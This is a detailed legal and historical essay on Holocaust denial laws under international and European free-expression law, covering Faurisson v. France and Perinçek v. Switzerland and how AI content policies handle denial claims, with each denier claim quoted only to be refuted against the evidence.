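# Holocaust Denial and Memory Laws in AI Content Policy under International Free-Expression Law

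## Holocaust denial, memory laws and the free-expression treaty

Holocaust denial means claiming that the Nazi genocide of the Jews did not happen, or disputing its scale, methods or intent. These claims are false. German records, physical remains and the testimony of killers and survivors document the murder of six million Jews by Nazi Germany, its allies and its collaborators. More than a dozen European states make Holocaust denial a crime, but the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) rejects laws that penalise opinions about historical facts. The Committee is the body of independent experts that interprets the main free-expression treaty. Companies that run social networks, and more recently companies that build AI models, have had to write their own rules on denial. They can base these rules on human rights law, national law, hate-speech rules or factual accuracy,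 which do not always lead to the same result.

### Denial, distortion and the evidence

Much official usage of the term "Holocaust denial" derives from the *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion*, which the member countries of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted by consensus in 2013. Under this definition, denial may include casting doubt on the gas chambers, the mass shootings or the deliberate starvation, or on the intention behind them. It also includes the accusation that Jews invented or exaggerated the genocide for money or political gain, a conspiracy theory that the German state's own files refute.

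Holocaust distortion acknowledges that the Holocaust happened but misrepresents or minimises its facts, causes or perpetrators. IHRA's examples include excusing collaborators, blaming the Jews for their own genocide, and shifting responsibility for the camps from Nazi Germany to other nations. Distortion overlaps with denial because IHRA lists denying the "extent" of the extermination under denial and grossly minimising the number of victims under distortion. A claim that 300,000 Jews died could therefore fall under either. That figure is false, since the killing centres alone account for about 2.7 million Jewish deaths.

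The UN General Assembly included IHRA's wording in *Holocaust denial* (2022), a resolution it adopted without a vote. The full text, in the German Mission to the UN's *UN General Assembly adopts Resolution on Holocaust Denial* (2022), further blurs the line between denial and distortion by heading IHRA's list of distortions "distortion and/or denial". It urges states and social media companies to take "active measures" against both. It does not ask states to make denial a crime, and it repeats the treaty's conditions for restricting speech. Neither the resolution nor IHRA's text is binding law.

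Within months of the war's end, Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg began presenting evidence of the genocide in court, relying largely on the Nazi leadership's own documents. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Combating Holocaust Denial*, these included reports by the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jewish civilians in the occupied Soviet Union, and the minutes of the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where officials discussed extending the killing to 11 million Jews across Europe. Otto Ohlendorf testified that his unit had killed 90,000 Jews. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, described the gassing of more than a million. Defendants blamed their superiors or said they had followed orders, but neither they nor their lawyers denied that the mass murder had happened.

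The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nuremberg War Crimes Tribunal Verdict Cites Nazi Murder of Six Million Jews* reported at the time that the judges cited an estimate of six million dead from Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportations. The same report gives a figure of three million for Auschwitz, taken from Höss, which was far too high. Historians now estimate that about one million Jews died there. The correction does not lower the total, because historians calculate it from German documents and from population data before and after the war, and never based it on Höss's figure. USHMM's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* lists about 2.7 million Jews murdered at five killing centres, about 2 million in shootings and related massacres at more than 1,500 places, between 800,000 and a million in ghettos and camps, and at least 250,000 elsewhere.

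The Germans also tried to destroy the evidence, and deniers have exploited the gaps. At Treblinka, in occupied Poland, the SS pulled down the gas chambers before abandoning the site. Researchers long assumed that nothing had survived and did not look. *The Heart of Terror*, by Sturdy Colls and Colls, describes how deniers then falsely argued that Treblinka had only been a transit camp. About 925,000 Jews died there. The educational site Holocaust Denial on Trial cites photographs that perpetrators took while the camp was running and an aerial photograph taken after its demolition. Scientific American's *Unearthing the Atrocities of Nazi Death Camps* reports that archaeologists have since found rubble of gas chambers at both Treblinka and Sobibór.

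By November 2025 Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, had identified five million victims by name, according to The Algemeiner's *Names of 5 Million of 6 Million Jews Killed in Holocaust* (2025). Relatives and friends supplied some of the information through "Pages of Testimony", which Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Have Identified the Names of Five Million Victims* describes. About a million victims remain unnamed, and many probably always will. The death toll does not depend on the list of names, so the missing names are no reason to doubt it.

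### Laws about the past

A memory law fixes or protects an account of past events. The historian Antoon De Baets (2018), in *Laws Governing the Historian's Free Expression*, uses the term broadly for any law that prescribes or prohibits views of historical figures, symbols, dates or events. The most important difference among these laws is whether they punish people who disagree. In 2001 France passed a commemorative law, which anyone may dispute, recognising the killing of the Armenians in 1915 as genocide. Parliament later tried to make denying that genocide a crime, but the Constitutional Council struck the law down in 2012. De Baets finds no international objection to memory laws that only commemorate, such as those creating a day of remembrance that citizens are free to ignore. The objection arises when the state punishes people for contradicting the official account or for refusing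 to affirm it.

Laws against Holocaust denial are the best-known punitive memory laws. De Baets counted at least 14 European countries that had adopted one in the 25 years or so before he wrote. Punitive memory laws can also protect a government from its critics. An Algerian decree of 2006 made it a crime to denigrate the security forces over their conduct in the internal conflict of 1992 to 2000. A law that protects the record of a well-documented genocide from lies has the same basic design, which partly explains why human rights lawyers distrust all such laws, including those whose history is correct.

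Prosecutors can also charge a denier under a hate-speech law, which punishes incitement against a group, if the denier uses a false account of history to incite. Under a pure denial law, they need only show that the defendant made the statement. De Baets accepts genocide denial laws only to the extent that they are really hate-speech laws.

### Articles 19 and 20 of the Covenant

The treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the UN adopted in 1966. By September 2017, 169 states had ratified it.

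Article 19(1) gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and allows no exceptions. The UN Human Rights Committee says this right covers opinions about history, so a state may not punish a person merely for believing that the Holocaust did not happen, even though the evidence thoroughly refutes that belief.

Article 19(2) protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". It covers deeply offensive speech, and it protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. However, it does not clearly treat Holocaust denial as an opinion. The statement that Treblinka had no gas chambers is a claim of fact, and the photographs and excavated rubble show that it is false. De Baets reads the Covenant as giving people a right to be wrong in their opinions about the past, but much weaker protection for false statements of fact. The Committee's phrase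 "opinions about historical facts" makes it less clear whether outright denial counts as an opinion or a false statement of fact.

The right to express an opinion, unlike the right to hold one, can be restricted. Under Article 19(3), a restriction must pass what lawyers call the three-part test. It must be set out in law. It must pursue an aim on a closed list: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. And it must be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

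The UN Human Rights Committee gives the example of a ban on shop advertising in any language but one, which comes from complaints against Canada over French-only signs in Quebec. If the ban is in a published statute precise enough for a shopkeeper to know what his sign may say, it passes the first part of the test. It can also pass the second part if the government says it wants to protect a community whose language is under pressure, because the rights of others can include the rights of people as members of a community. It fails on necessity, because the government could protect the language without silencing anyone, for instance by requiring signs in both languages. By contrast, the Committee accepted the transfer of a Canadian teacher out of the classroom after he had published material hostile to a religious community. The transfer protected the children of that faith in the school district,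 and he kept a job.

The list is closed and, as De Baets points out, does not include "protection of memory" or national pride. A government defending a denial law therefore has to rely on a listed ground, usually the reputations or rights of survivors and their families, or public order. It also has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A law passed under it must still satisfy the three-part test, and UN experts have proposed six factors, known as the Rabat threshold test, for deciding when speech is serious enough to punish. Denial is harder to classify as incitement when the denier does not call for any action. IHRA regards denial in all its forms as an expression of antisemitism because it casts the victims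 as liars and clears the Nazis of guilt. On that view, the claim is itself hostile. But De Baets reports that it remains unsettled whether a speaker can incite by insinuation alone.

### Whom these texts bind

The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it, and each must bring its law into line. A general comment carries less force because the treaty allows the Committee to issue such comments to states but does not oblige states to agree with them. The comments matter in practice because the Committee applies its interpretation when it reviews governments' records, and because courts consult that interpretation. In 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that it need not follow the Committee's interpretation but should give it great weight.

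Under a separate treaty, the first Optional Protocol, a person who has exhausted the national courts can file a complaint against a state that has joined the protocol. The Committee then publishes its "views" on whether that state broke the Covenant. The Committee considers these views authoritative and expects states to act on them in good faith, but it cannot enforce them. The United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, has not joined the protocol. It ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech protected by the US Constitution.

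The Covenant affects companies only through the national laws they have to obey. The UN Human Rights Committee places the Covenant's duties on states, including a duty to protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, so far as that right can apply between private parties.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, including those in the Covenant. Under the principles, a company should find out how its business may harm people's rights, prevent or reduce that harm, and help to remedy any harm it has caused. The principles create no new legal obligation, and no court enforces them as such. A company can still adopt them as its own standard, and on that basis Meta's Oversight Board has judged the company's 2020 ban on Holocaust denial.

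The three-part test needs some adjustment before it can be applied to a company. De Baets notes that only states may restrict expression under the Covenant, and a company's terms of service are not law, so every private rule would fail the first step if the test were applied literally. The usual answer is to require company rules to have the qualities that make law tolerable, which means being public and precise enough for users to follow. The necessity step also changes, because companies have different measures available. A company cannot imprison anyone, but it can label a post, show it to fewer people, delete it or close the account, and the test favours the mildest measure that works.

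### What an AI model can do with a denial claim

Most of this law assumes that a person speaks and an authority restricts the speech. An AI model doesn't fit this assumption well, because it can handle the same false claim in at least four ways. One example is the claim that Treblinka was only a transit camp, which the transport records and the remains of the gas chambers disprove.

Suppose a student asks what Treblinka was, and the model misinforms the student by answering with the false sentence. The assertion comes from the model, and no user holds that opinion or wanted to express it, so it is hard to say whose freedom a rule against it would restrict.

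Another user asks for an essay arguing that Treblinka was a transit camp, which he plans to post under his own name. The essay is requested text, and his expression is at stake even if he did not write the words. He can still write the essay himself if the AI refuses, so it is debatable whether a refusal restricts his expression or only withholds help.

Suppose a teacher asks an AI model what deniers say about Treblinka and how archaeologists answered them. The model has to quote or paraphrase the deniers' claims to explain why they are false. A rule that blocked this would keep people from learning the refutation, and it most directly concerns the freedom to seek and receive information.

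Finally, a social network may use a model to identify which users' posts break its ban on denial. If the model makes an error, the network may remove a survivor's post that quotes a denier to rebut him, or leave the denier's own post up. Of the four uses, this comes closest to the situation the three-part test was made for.

A content policy sets out what a company's users may post or request and what its model may produce. Engineers put it into effect through training, system instructions and filters. In training, a model first learns from an enormous body of text, which can include denial tracts as well as histories. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, often scored against written guidelines, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely but never certain. System instructions are text that the developer, or a business using the model,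 places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Adding a line there can change the answers everyone gets within minutes, for better or worse, without retraining. Filters are separate programs, often AI classifiers themselves, that screen requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. A crude filter that reacts to the words of a denial claim will block a teacher discussing the claim as well as a denier making it.

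## The first denial laws and Faurisson v. France, 1985–1996

### Germany and section 130(3)

German courts convicted Holocaust deniers long before Germany had a specific offence of denial. According to Pech's *The Law of Holocaust Denial in Europe* (2009), prosecutors charged them with breaches of public order, insult or defaming the memory of the dead. In a 1979 civil case, the Federal Court of Justice ruled for a man whose grandfather had died in Auschwitz. He had sued over pamphlets that called the murder of millions of Jews a "Zionist swindle", a claim that German documents and the killers' own testimony show to be false. The court reasoned that the Nazi persecution had made the Jews living in Germany a distinct group, and that denial insults every member of it, including those born after the war.

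An attempt to make Holocaust denial a specific offence in Germany failed in 1985. Parliament instead allowed prosecutors to bring some insult cases without a victim's complaint. It created the specific offence in 1994, as section 130(3) of the criminal code. Pech considers this step more symbolic than legally necessary.

Section 130(3) applies to anyone who, in public or at a meeting, approves of, denies or trivialises an act of genocide committed under Nazi rule, in a manner likely to disturb the public peace. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The public-peace condition formally narrows the offence, but Pech finds that German courts presume denial always meets it. They also read "trivialises" broadly enough to convict people who play down the number of gas chamber victims.

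The official justification has two parts. First, Germany's post-war constitution allows the state to act against people who would use democratic freedoms to abolish democracy. Second, Holocaust denial is a proven falsehood. In April 1994, a few months before parliament passed section 130(3), the Federal Constitutional Court considered an order requiring a far-right association to stop its own conference if any speaker denied the persecution of the Jews. The court said the constitution protects opinions, however baseless or hurtful, but not factual claims already proven false, because these contribute nothing to public debate. It put Holocaust denial among the false claims, citing eyewitnesses, documents, earlier trials and historical research.

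Pech disagrees, arguing that even bare Holocaust denial should count as an opinion, which the state would need a further reason to restrict. Three months earlier, the same court had treated denial of German responsibility for the outbreak of the Second World War as a protected opinion. The judges may have had doubts too, because they added that even if Holocaust denial formed part of an opinion, the law protecting Jews in Germany from insult would prevail. Pech suspects that the real reason for the ruling was Germany's special moral responsibility towards them.

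### France and the Gayssot Act

French lawmakers relied more on what they thought deniers were trying to achieve than on the falsity of denial. France had punished racist speech since 1972, and in 1981 a Paris civil court ruled against Robert Faurisson, a literature professor at Lyon who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to kill people. The court found that he had failed to show the caution and neutrality expected of an academic. But the criminal law often could not be used against writers like him. A 2026 report by the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, cites the explanation given in 1990 that deniers usually worded their texts carefully enough to avoid the existing offences of incitement, racial insult and defamation.

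In May 1990, while the far-right National Front was gaining support, vandals desecrated a Jewish cemetery at Carpentras in southern France. A court later convicted four men with neo-Nazi sympathies. The attack persuaded the government to back a bill by Jean-Claude Gayssot, a Communist deputy. His first draft covered every crime against humanity on which a French or international court had ruled, but amendments narrowed it to Nazi crimes. Opponents warned that the bill would create an official truth that would hinder historians. The Senate rejected it three times, but the Assembly overruled the Senate. Nobody referred the Act to the Constitutional Council before it took effect in July 1990.

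The Act added Article 24 bis to the press law of 1881. Prosecutors have to establish four things:

- **The crime disputed.** It must be a crime against humanity as the Nuremberg tribunal's charter defines it, committed by members of an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal or by someone whom a French or international court has convicted of such a crime.
- **The act of disputing it.** The French verb is *contester*, which Pech points out is wider than "deny". French courts apply it to doubt, insinuation and gross minimisation as well as to flat denial.
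- **Publicity.** The speaker must have used one of the means listed in the press law, such as a speech at a public meeting, print or the internet.
- **Bad faith.** The article does not mention it, but judges look for it.

The penalty is up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. *Décision n° 2015* (2015), a file of legal texts that the Conseil constitutionnel compiled for a later challenge, shows that the 1990 version took its penalties from another article and that parliament wrote the present figures into it in 2014. Since 2021, public officials who commit the offence in the course of their duties have faced three years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

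In 1997 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, held that disputing the number of victims at a particular camp is not in itself an offence, although grossly reducing it in bad faith is. A historian can therefore correct Höss's inflated figure for Auschwitz without committing an offence.

The same court has been stricter about minimisation. In 2020 it ruled on the case of a man who had called the Vel d'Hiv round-up a minor episode of the deportations. That description is false. French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in July 1942, and the Germans murdered most of them at Auschwitz. The man argued that French policemen, whom no court had convicted, had carried out the arrests. The court replied that it was enough that convicted persons or members of the criminal organisations had decided on or organised the crime.

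The bad-faith requirement is weaker than it sounds. The Assemblée nationale report quotes the law professor Evan Raschel, who finds that courts require only that the defendant knew he was publishing a denialist statement, not that he intended to arouse racist feeling. In 2016 the Constitutional Council upheld the article, reasoning that denying Nazi crimes against humanity is in itself racist and antisemitic. It added that the article neither aims to prevent historical debate nor has that effect.

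Parliament is still revising these rules. The bill that the 2026 report examined would have written much of the case law into the article, but its backers withdrew it in April 2026. The government presented a replacement in July. It would tighten the press law's treatment of denialist writings (Oury, *Lutte contre le racisme et l'antisémitisme*, 2026) and bar elected officials from office if they are convicted of denial (Public Sénat, *Lutte contre le racisme et antisémitisme*). The Senate is due to debate it on 14 December 2026 (Public Sénat, *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme*, 2026).

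### Canada and the United States

Canada's Supreme Court took a different view of false speech in *R. v. Zundel* (1992). Ernst Zundel, a Toronto publisher, had distributed a pamphlet claiming that the murder of six million Jews was a fraud. German records, and population data from before and after the war, disprove that claim. Canada had no denial law, so prosecutors used an old offence of spreading false news. They had to prove that Zundel knew his statement was false and that it was likely to harm a public interest. Juries convicted him in 1985 and, after he won a retrial, again in 1988.

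The Supreme Court struck down the offence by four votes to three. The majority held that the constitution's guarantee of free expression protects even deliberate lies, so the state must justify punishing them. It found no adequate justification. The offence descended from an English statute of 1275 that protected the nobility from slander, and the majority refused to reinterpret it as a law against racism. The majority also considered harm to "a public interest" so vague that prosecutors could use the offence against almost any unpopular claim.

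Canadian deniers can still face charges if they promote hatred. In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence of wilfully promoting hatred against a group. In 2022, the Canadian parliament made it a crime to wilfully promote antisemitism by condoning, denying or downplaying the Holocaust. A false statement about history is not enough for a conviction under either offence.

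In the United States, a law like France's would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Merely denying the Holocaust does not meet that test. The falsity of the claim does not remove its protection either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that false statements have no constitutional protection at all. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an American company may ban Holocaust denial from its own service.

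### Faurisson's interview and conviction

In September 1990, two months after the Gayssot Act became law, the monthly magazine *Le Choc du Mois* published an interview with Faurisson. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Robert Faurisson v. France* (1996) reproduces the two passages he was convicted for. In one, he said he had excellent reasons not to believe in a policy of exterminating the Jews or in "the magic gas chamber". In the other, he said he wanted every French citizen to realise that "the myth of the gas chambers is a dishonest fabrication", and claimed that the victors at Nuremberg had endorsed it. These statements are false, as Höss's testimony and the ruins of the gas chambers at Auschwitz show.

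Eleven associations of resistance fighters and former deportees brought a private criminal action against Faurisson and the magazine's editor, Patrice Boizeau. A Paris court convicted both men in April 1991 and ordered them to pay 326,832 francs in fines and costs. In December 1992 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions and raised the total to 374,045.50 francs, including compensation for the associations.

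Faurisson complained to the Committee in January 1993. He had not appealed to the Court of Cassation first, and this would normally have barred his complaint. But Boizeau had appealed there and lost in December 1994, so the Committee saw no point in requiring Faurisson to appeal too. It rejected his complaints about judicial bias and double prosecution as unsubstantiated and agreed to examine the rest under Article 19.

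### The arguments on each side

Faurisson said the Act turned the Nuremberg judgment into dogma and was aimed at him personally. He conceded that freedom of expression has limits but claimed an unlimited freedom to doubt and do research. To show that the tribunal was fallible, he pointed out that the indictment had blamed the Germans for the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn, which the Soviets had committed, and that a Soviet commission had put the Auschwitz death toll at four million.

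Both points are correct, but they don't support his conclusion. The judges did not convict anyone of the Katyn massacre, and the estimate of six million Jewish dead never depended on the Soviet figure. Faurisson also said that nobody had found a written order for the extermination, and that the gas chamber shown to visitors at Auschwitz was a reconstruction on a different site. The Einsatzgruppen reports and the minutes of the Wannsee Conference document the extermination policy without such an order. The gas chamber in the main camp is a partly restored room in its original building. Most gassings took place at nearby Birkenau, where the ruins of the gas chambers remain.

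Faurisson's better argument was a legal one, which he took from another French defendant, Philippe Costa. Costa had proposed replacing the Act with a law that would protect people from incitement to racial hatred and leave historical research alone. Faurisson also noted that Simone Veil, a French politician who had survived Auschwitz, had criticised the Act.

The French government first tried to have the complaint dismissed without any balancing of interests. It relied on Article 5 of the Covenant, which gives nobody a right to engage in activities aimed at destroying the rights of others, and on the Article 20 duty to prohibit incitement. In a 1983 case against Canada, the Committee had refused to examine a complaint about telephone messages that advocated racial hatred.

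France argued in the alternative that the Act passed the three-part test. It said the Act was precise, because judges only had to decide whether a publication denied crimes that a court had already established, and that it protected the rights and reputations of others as well as public order and morals. France also said the Act was necessary because denial had become a "subtle form of contemporary anti-semitism" that earlier laws did not cover. Faurisson had told the Committee that the Act enshrined "the orthodox Jewish version" of the war, and the government replied that he was accusing the Jews of inventing their own extermination.

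### The three-part test

The Committee adopted its decision in November 1996 and found no violation. It treated the conviction as a restriction on expression that France had to justify under Article 19(3), and did not accept France's argument that denial fell outside the Covenant's protection.

The conviction passed the first step because the Gayssot Act was a published law, but the Committee's case law also requires the law itself to comply with the Covenant. The Committee held that the conviction did not interfere with Faurisson's right to hold and express an opinion in general, because the French court had convicted him of violating the rights and reputation of others. It accepted the Act "as read, interpreted and applied to the author's case by the French courts".

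At the second step, the Committee found that Faurisson's statements, read in their full context, could raise or strengthen antisemitic feeling. Restricting them therefore protected the rights of others, in this case the Jewish community's interest in living without fear of an atmosphere of antisemitism.

The Committee's weakest reasoning concerns necessity. It noted France's argument that the Act served the struggle against racism, and a minister's description of Holocaust denial as the principal vehicle for antisemitism. Because it saw nothing in the material before it that undermined this position, it declared the restriction necessary. It did not ask whether a narrower law would have worked, even though Faurisson had proposed one. It also cited no evidence of the Act's effects and came close to requiring Faurisson to disprove the government's case.

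The Committee approved Faurisson's conviction without approving the Gayssot Act itself, saying that its task was to judge individual complaints, not to criticise laws in the abstract. It said that applying the Act in other circumstances might produce results incompatible with the Covenant, and it did not decide whether a state may punish denial alone. Whether the Committee's 2011 general comment later overruled the decision is disputed.

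### The separate opinions

Thomas Buergenthal, a survivor of Auschwitz and Sachsenhausen, withdrew from the case. Seven of the members who took part signed separate opinions. All seven agreed with the result, but most had serious doubts about the Act.

Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer wrote the most detailed opinion, which Eckart Klein co-signed. They observed that the Act did not require incitement and that Faurisson's words did not clearly amount to it. But they thought a narrow incitement law might fail to protect people where statements form part of a pattern of incitement, or where speakers who want to spread hatred choose sophisticated language to avoid prosecution. In the France of that time, they wrote, Holocaust denial could be a form of incitement to antisemitism because it implied, under cover of impartial research, that the victims had made up their suffering, and not because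 of "the mere challenge to well-documented historical facts".

Evatt and Kretzmer then criticised the Act more severely than the Committee had. Its wording seemed to prohibit even genuine research on matters that the Nuremberg tribunal had decided. It did not tie liability to the author's intent or to the publication's tendency to incite antisemitism. They therefore concluded that the Act's restrictions failed the proportionality test, and that a less drastic law could have achieved the same aim.

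They still upheld the conviction, because the French courts had examined Faurisson's words in detail. In the interview he had singled out Jewish historians for prosecution and implied that Jews had invented the gas chambers for their own purposes. They thought that punishing him for this did not affect his freedom of research. Cecilia Medina Quiroga agreed, and said a determining factor for her was that the French court had applied the Act in line with the Covenant.

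Rajsoomer Lallah objected that the Act made the bare denial of historical facts a crime. Parliament had assumed that denial is always antisemitic, so the accused could not contest that assumption before an independent court. In his view, the French courts had corrected this by finding that Faurisson's statements tended to revive Nazi doctrine and strengthen antisemitism. He regarded the statements as incitement, which France could prohibit under Article 20(2), and he distrusted the wider grounds for restriction in Article 19(3). Nisuke Ando feared that courts might interpret *contester* too loosely and suggested replacing the Act with a law against well-defined antisemitic acts.

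Prafullachandra Bhagwati was the most favourable to the Act, though he reached his conclusion "under the greatest reluctance". He wrote that a law against merely denying a historical event would breach the Covenant. But he accepted France's argument that denying the gas chambers necessarily fuels hostility to Jews, since it presents them as having invented a lie.

These opinions depend heavily on French judges checking for hostility or its likely effects. The judges did so in Faurisson's case, but later case law does not require them to find a racist aim, and the Constitutional Council's 2016 ruling adopts the assumption that Lallah criticised. French law therefore does not guarantee later defendants the safeguard that persuaded several members.

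### A denier who shows no hostility

Suppose a man writes on a public website that he has read the sources and doubts that Treblinka had gas chambers. He is wrong, since archaeologists have found the rubble of the chambers. He does not mention Jews, accuses nobody of lying, and has no history of antisemitism. A French court could probably still convict him, because Article 24 bis covers expressions of doubt and judges need not find a racist motive.

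The answer is less certain under the Committee's reasoning. In assessing aim, the Committee looked at the likely effect of Faurisson's statements and did not require proof of his motive, so its reasoning could cover a polite denier. The minister's generalisation about denial and antisemitism would also apply to him. But the statements the Committee examined included an accusation of dishonest fabrication. It also expressly warned that the Act might breach the Covenant on different facts, and this man's case is a plausible example.

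Evatt, Kretzmer, Klein and Medina Quiroga would probably find a violation unless the state could show that his post was part of a pattern of incitement. Lallah would also want a court to find incitement. Bhagwati's view is harder to predict, because he objected to punishing the mere denial of a historical event but also thought that denying the gas chambers necessarily accuses Jews of fraud.

That last point, with which IHRA agrees, is the best argument for punishing Faurisson, since he cannot dispute the gas chambers without casting doubt on the survivors who described them. But people also repeat falsehoods because they have read a bad source and never considered what the claim implies. A conviction based on the implication alone would treat the ignorant and the malicious alike, and Evatt and Kretzmer objected in their opinion to a law that makes no such distinction. *Faurisson* is therefore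 good authority for punishing denial that accuses Jews of fabricating the genocide, but it gives only weak support for punishing a mistaken statement about Treblinka.

Intent is an even less useful guide when no human wrote the statement, as with the posts by Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's xAI, that later led to a French criminal case. Evatt and Kretzmer's other criterion, whether a publication tends to incite antisemitism, can apply to text written by a person or an AI.

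## European courts and EU law on denial since 1998

A convicted denier in Europe can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the state concerned. The Court is separate from the European Union and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now covers 46 countries. In a 2015 judgment, the Court listed 17 earlier complaints about penalties for Holocaust denial and other statements on Nazi crimes. The Court and its former screening body, the European Commission of Human Rights, had rejected all 17 as inadmissible.

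### Abuse of rights and the balancing test

Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions under much the same three-part test as the Covenant. To show that a restriction is "necessary in a democratic society", a state has to identify a pressing social need and give relevant and sufficient reasons. The Court allows national authorities some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation, in judging this, but very little for political speech.

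Under Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, nothing in the Convention gives anyone a right to engage in activities aimed at destroying the rights it protects. The *Guide on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, describes the article's purpose as stopping totalitarian or extremist groups from exploiting democratic freedoms. The guide lists denial of clearly established historical facts, such as the Holocaust, among the aims that Article 17 bars.

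When the Court applies Article 17 directly, the speech loses the protection of Article 10, and the Court rejects the case without asking whether the law was clear or the sentence excessive. In principle, a man jailed for five years over a leaflet would lose as quickly as a man fined €100. Under Article 10, the jailed man could argue that five years was too long.

The Court can also combine the two articles by examining the conviction under Article 10 but treating the speaker's abuse of rights as a strong reason to find the conviction necessary. It chooses between these methods case by case, and its judges have criticised it for doing so inconsistently.

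The Covenant has its own version of Article 17, which France invoked unsuccessfully against Faurisson. Kučs (2014), in *Denial of Genocide and Crimes against Humanity*, points out that since that case the UN Human Rights Committee has not excluded any speech from protection in advance. If a denier complains to the Committee, it will therefore test, however lightly, whether his conviction was necessary, which the European Court of Human Rights may not do.

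### From Pétain's defenders to Garaudy

The Court first put Holocaust denial outside the protection of Article 10 in a case about praise for Marshal Pétain, the leader of France's wartime Vichy government, not about denial. In 1984 Marie-François Lehideux, a former Vichy minister, and Jacques Isorni, once Pétain's lawyer, placed a full-page advertisement in *Le Monde* claiming that Pétain had played a double game that protected the French from the Germans. The advertisement did not mention Vichy's persecution of the Jews, whom French police had rounded up for deportation, and was closer to distortion than to denial. French courts convicted both men of publicly defending the crimes of collaboration and ordered them to pay a symbolic franc in damages.

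In *Lehideux and Isorni v. France* (1998), the Court found a violation of Article 10. It thought the text's silence about the persecution was morally reprehensible, but historians were still debating the double-game theory and the text did not justify pro-Nazi policies. Forty years had passed, and the Court considered a criminal conviction too serious a response when civil remedies were available. In passing, it contrasted this debate with "clearly established historical facts", such as the Holocaust, whose denial Article 17 would remove from protection.

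Pech thinks the Court should never have created that category. He objects that it makes denial an automatic abuse of rights, which replaces a low standard of scrutiny with no scrutiny.

The Strasbourg court applied Article 17 against the French philosopher Roger Garaudy in 2003. In a book on what he called the founding myths of Israeli politics, Garaudy disputed the gas chambers and the number of Jewish dead. Both claims are false, as Höss's testimony and the wartime population losses show. French courts convicted him of denial under the Gayssot Act, and also of racial defamation and incitement. The Strasbourg court held that historians do not debate whether the Holocaust happened, and that Garaudy's real aim was to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse its victims of falsifying history. It therefore relied on Article 17 to reject his complaint about the denial conviction. It gave a fuller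 examination to the defamation and incitement convictions, which concerned the speech most directly aimed at living people, and found them justified under Article 10.

The Court has not chosen between Article 17 and Article 10 according to the gravity of the speech. In *Witzsch v. Germany (no. 2)* (2005), it applied Article 17 to a man who had denied only that Hitler and the Nazi party planned and organised the killing. That claim is also false, since the minutes of the Wannsee Conference record officials planning the killing. Yet in *Gollnisch v. France* (2011), the Court applied Article 10 to a politician who had questioned the number of dead and called the gas chambers a matter for historians, although historians settled their existence long ago.

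### Perinçek v. Switzerland

In 2005, Doğu Perinçek, chairman of the Turkish Workers' Party, said at three public events in Switzerland that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie". He accepted that massacres and mass deportations had taken place, but denied that they were genocide and blamed Western and Russian "imperialists". He was wrong, because historians have documented both the killings and the intent behind them.

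Swiss law punished the denial of any genocide on racist grounds, and a court in Lausanne convicted Perinçek in March 2007 (Federal Office of Justice, *Perinçek conviction violated ECHR*, 2015). A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 by five votes to two. The Grand Chamber upheld that finding in October 2015 by ten votes to seven (Voorhoof, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2016).

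The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the events were genocide, or whether a state may in principle punish genocide denial. It considered the Swiss law clear enough for Perinçek to foresee a prosecution. It accepted that the conviction was meant to protect the dignity of present-day Armenians, but rejected Switzerland's claim that it was also meant to prevent disorder. The government's only evidence for that claim was two opposing rallies held a year before the speeches, and nobody had shown that they led to clashes.

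On necessity, the European Court of Human Rights weighed these points in Perinçek's favour:

- He spoke as a politician on a matter of public interest. He did not call the Armenians liars, express contempt for the victims or call for hatred.
- Switzerland had no direct link to the events, and relations between Turks and Armenians there were not tense.
- About ninety years had passed, and very few survivors can have been alive.
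- No treaty in force for Switzerland required it to punish genocide denial as such.
- The Swiss courts had relied on a general consensus about the events and had barely considered his freedom of expression.
- A criminal conviction is one of the most serious restrictions on speech, whatever the sentence.

In assessing Switzerland's treaty obligations, the Court quoted the UN Committee's objection, in paragraph 49 of *General comment No. 34*, to laws on opinions about history. It called most UN bodies' statements on the subject inconclusive.

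### Why the Holocaust is treated differently

The Court presumed that Holocaust denial incites hatred, so it did not have to apply the same factors there, which would have made some of its earlier decisions hard to defend. It justified punishing such denial less by the certainty of the facts than by the history of the countries concerned. The cases before it had come from Austria, Belgium, France and Germany. In that context, the Court wrote, Holocaust denial "must invariably be seen as connoting an antidemocratic ideology and anti-Semitism", even when presented as impartial research. It added that states which had experienced the Nazi horrors could have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from those crimes by outlawing their denial.

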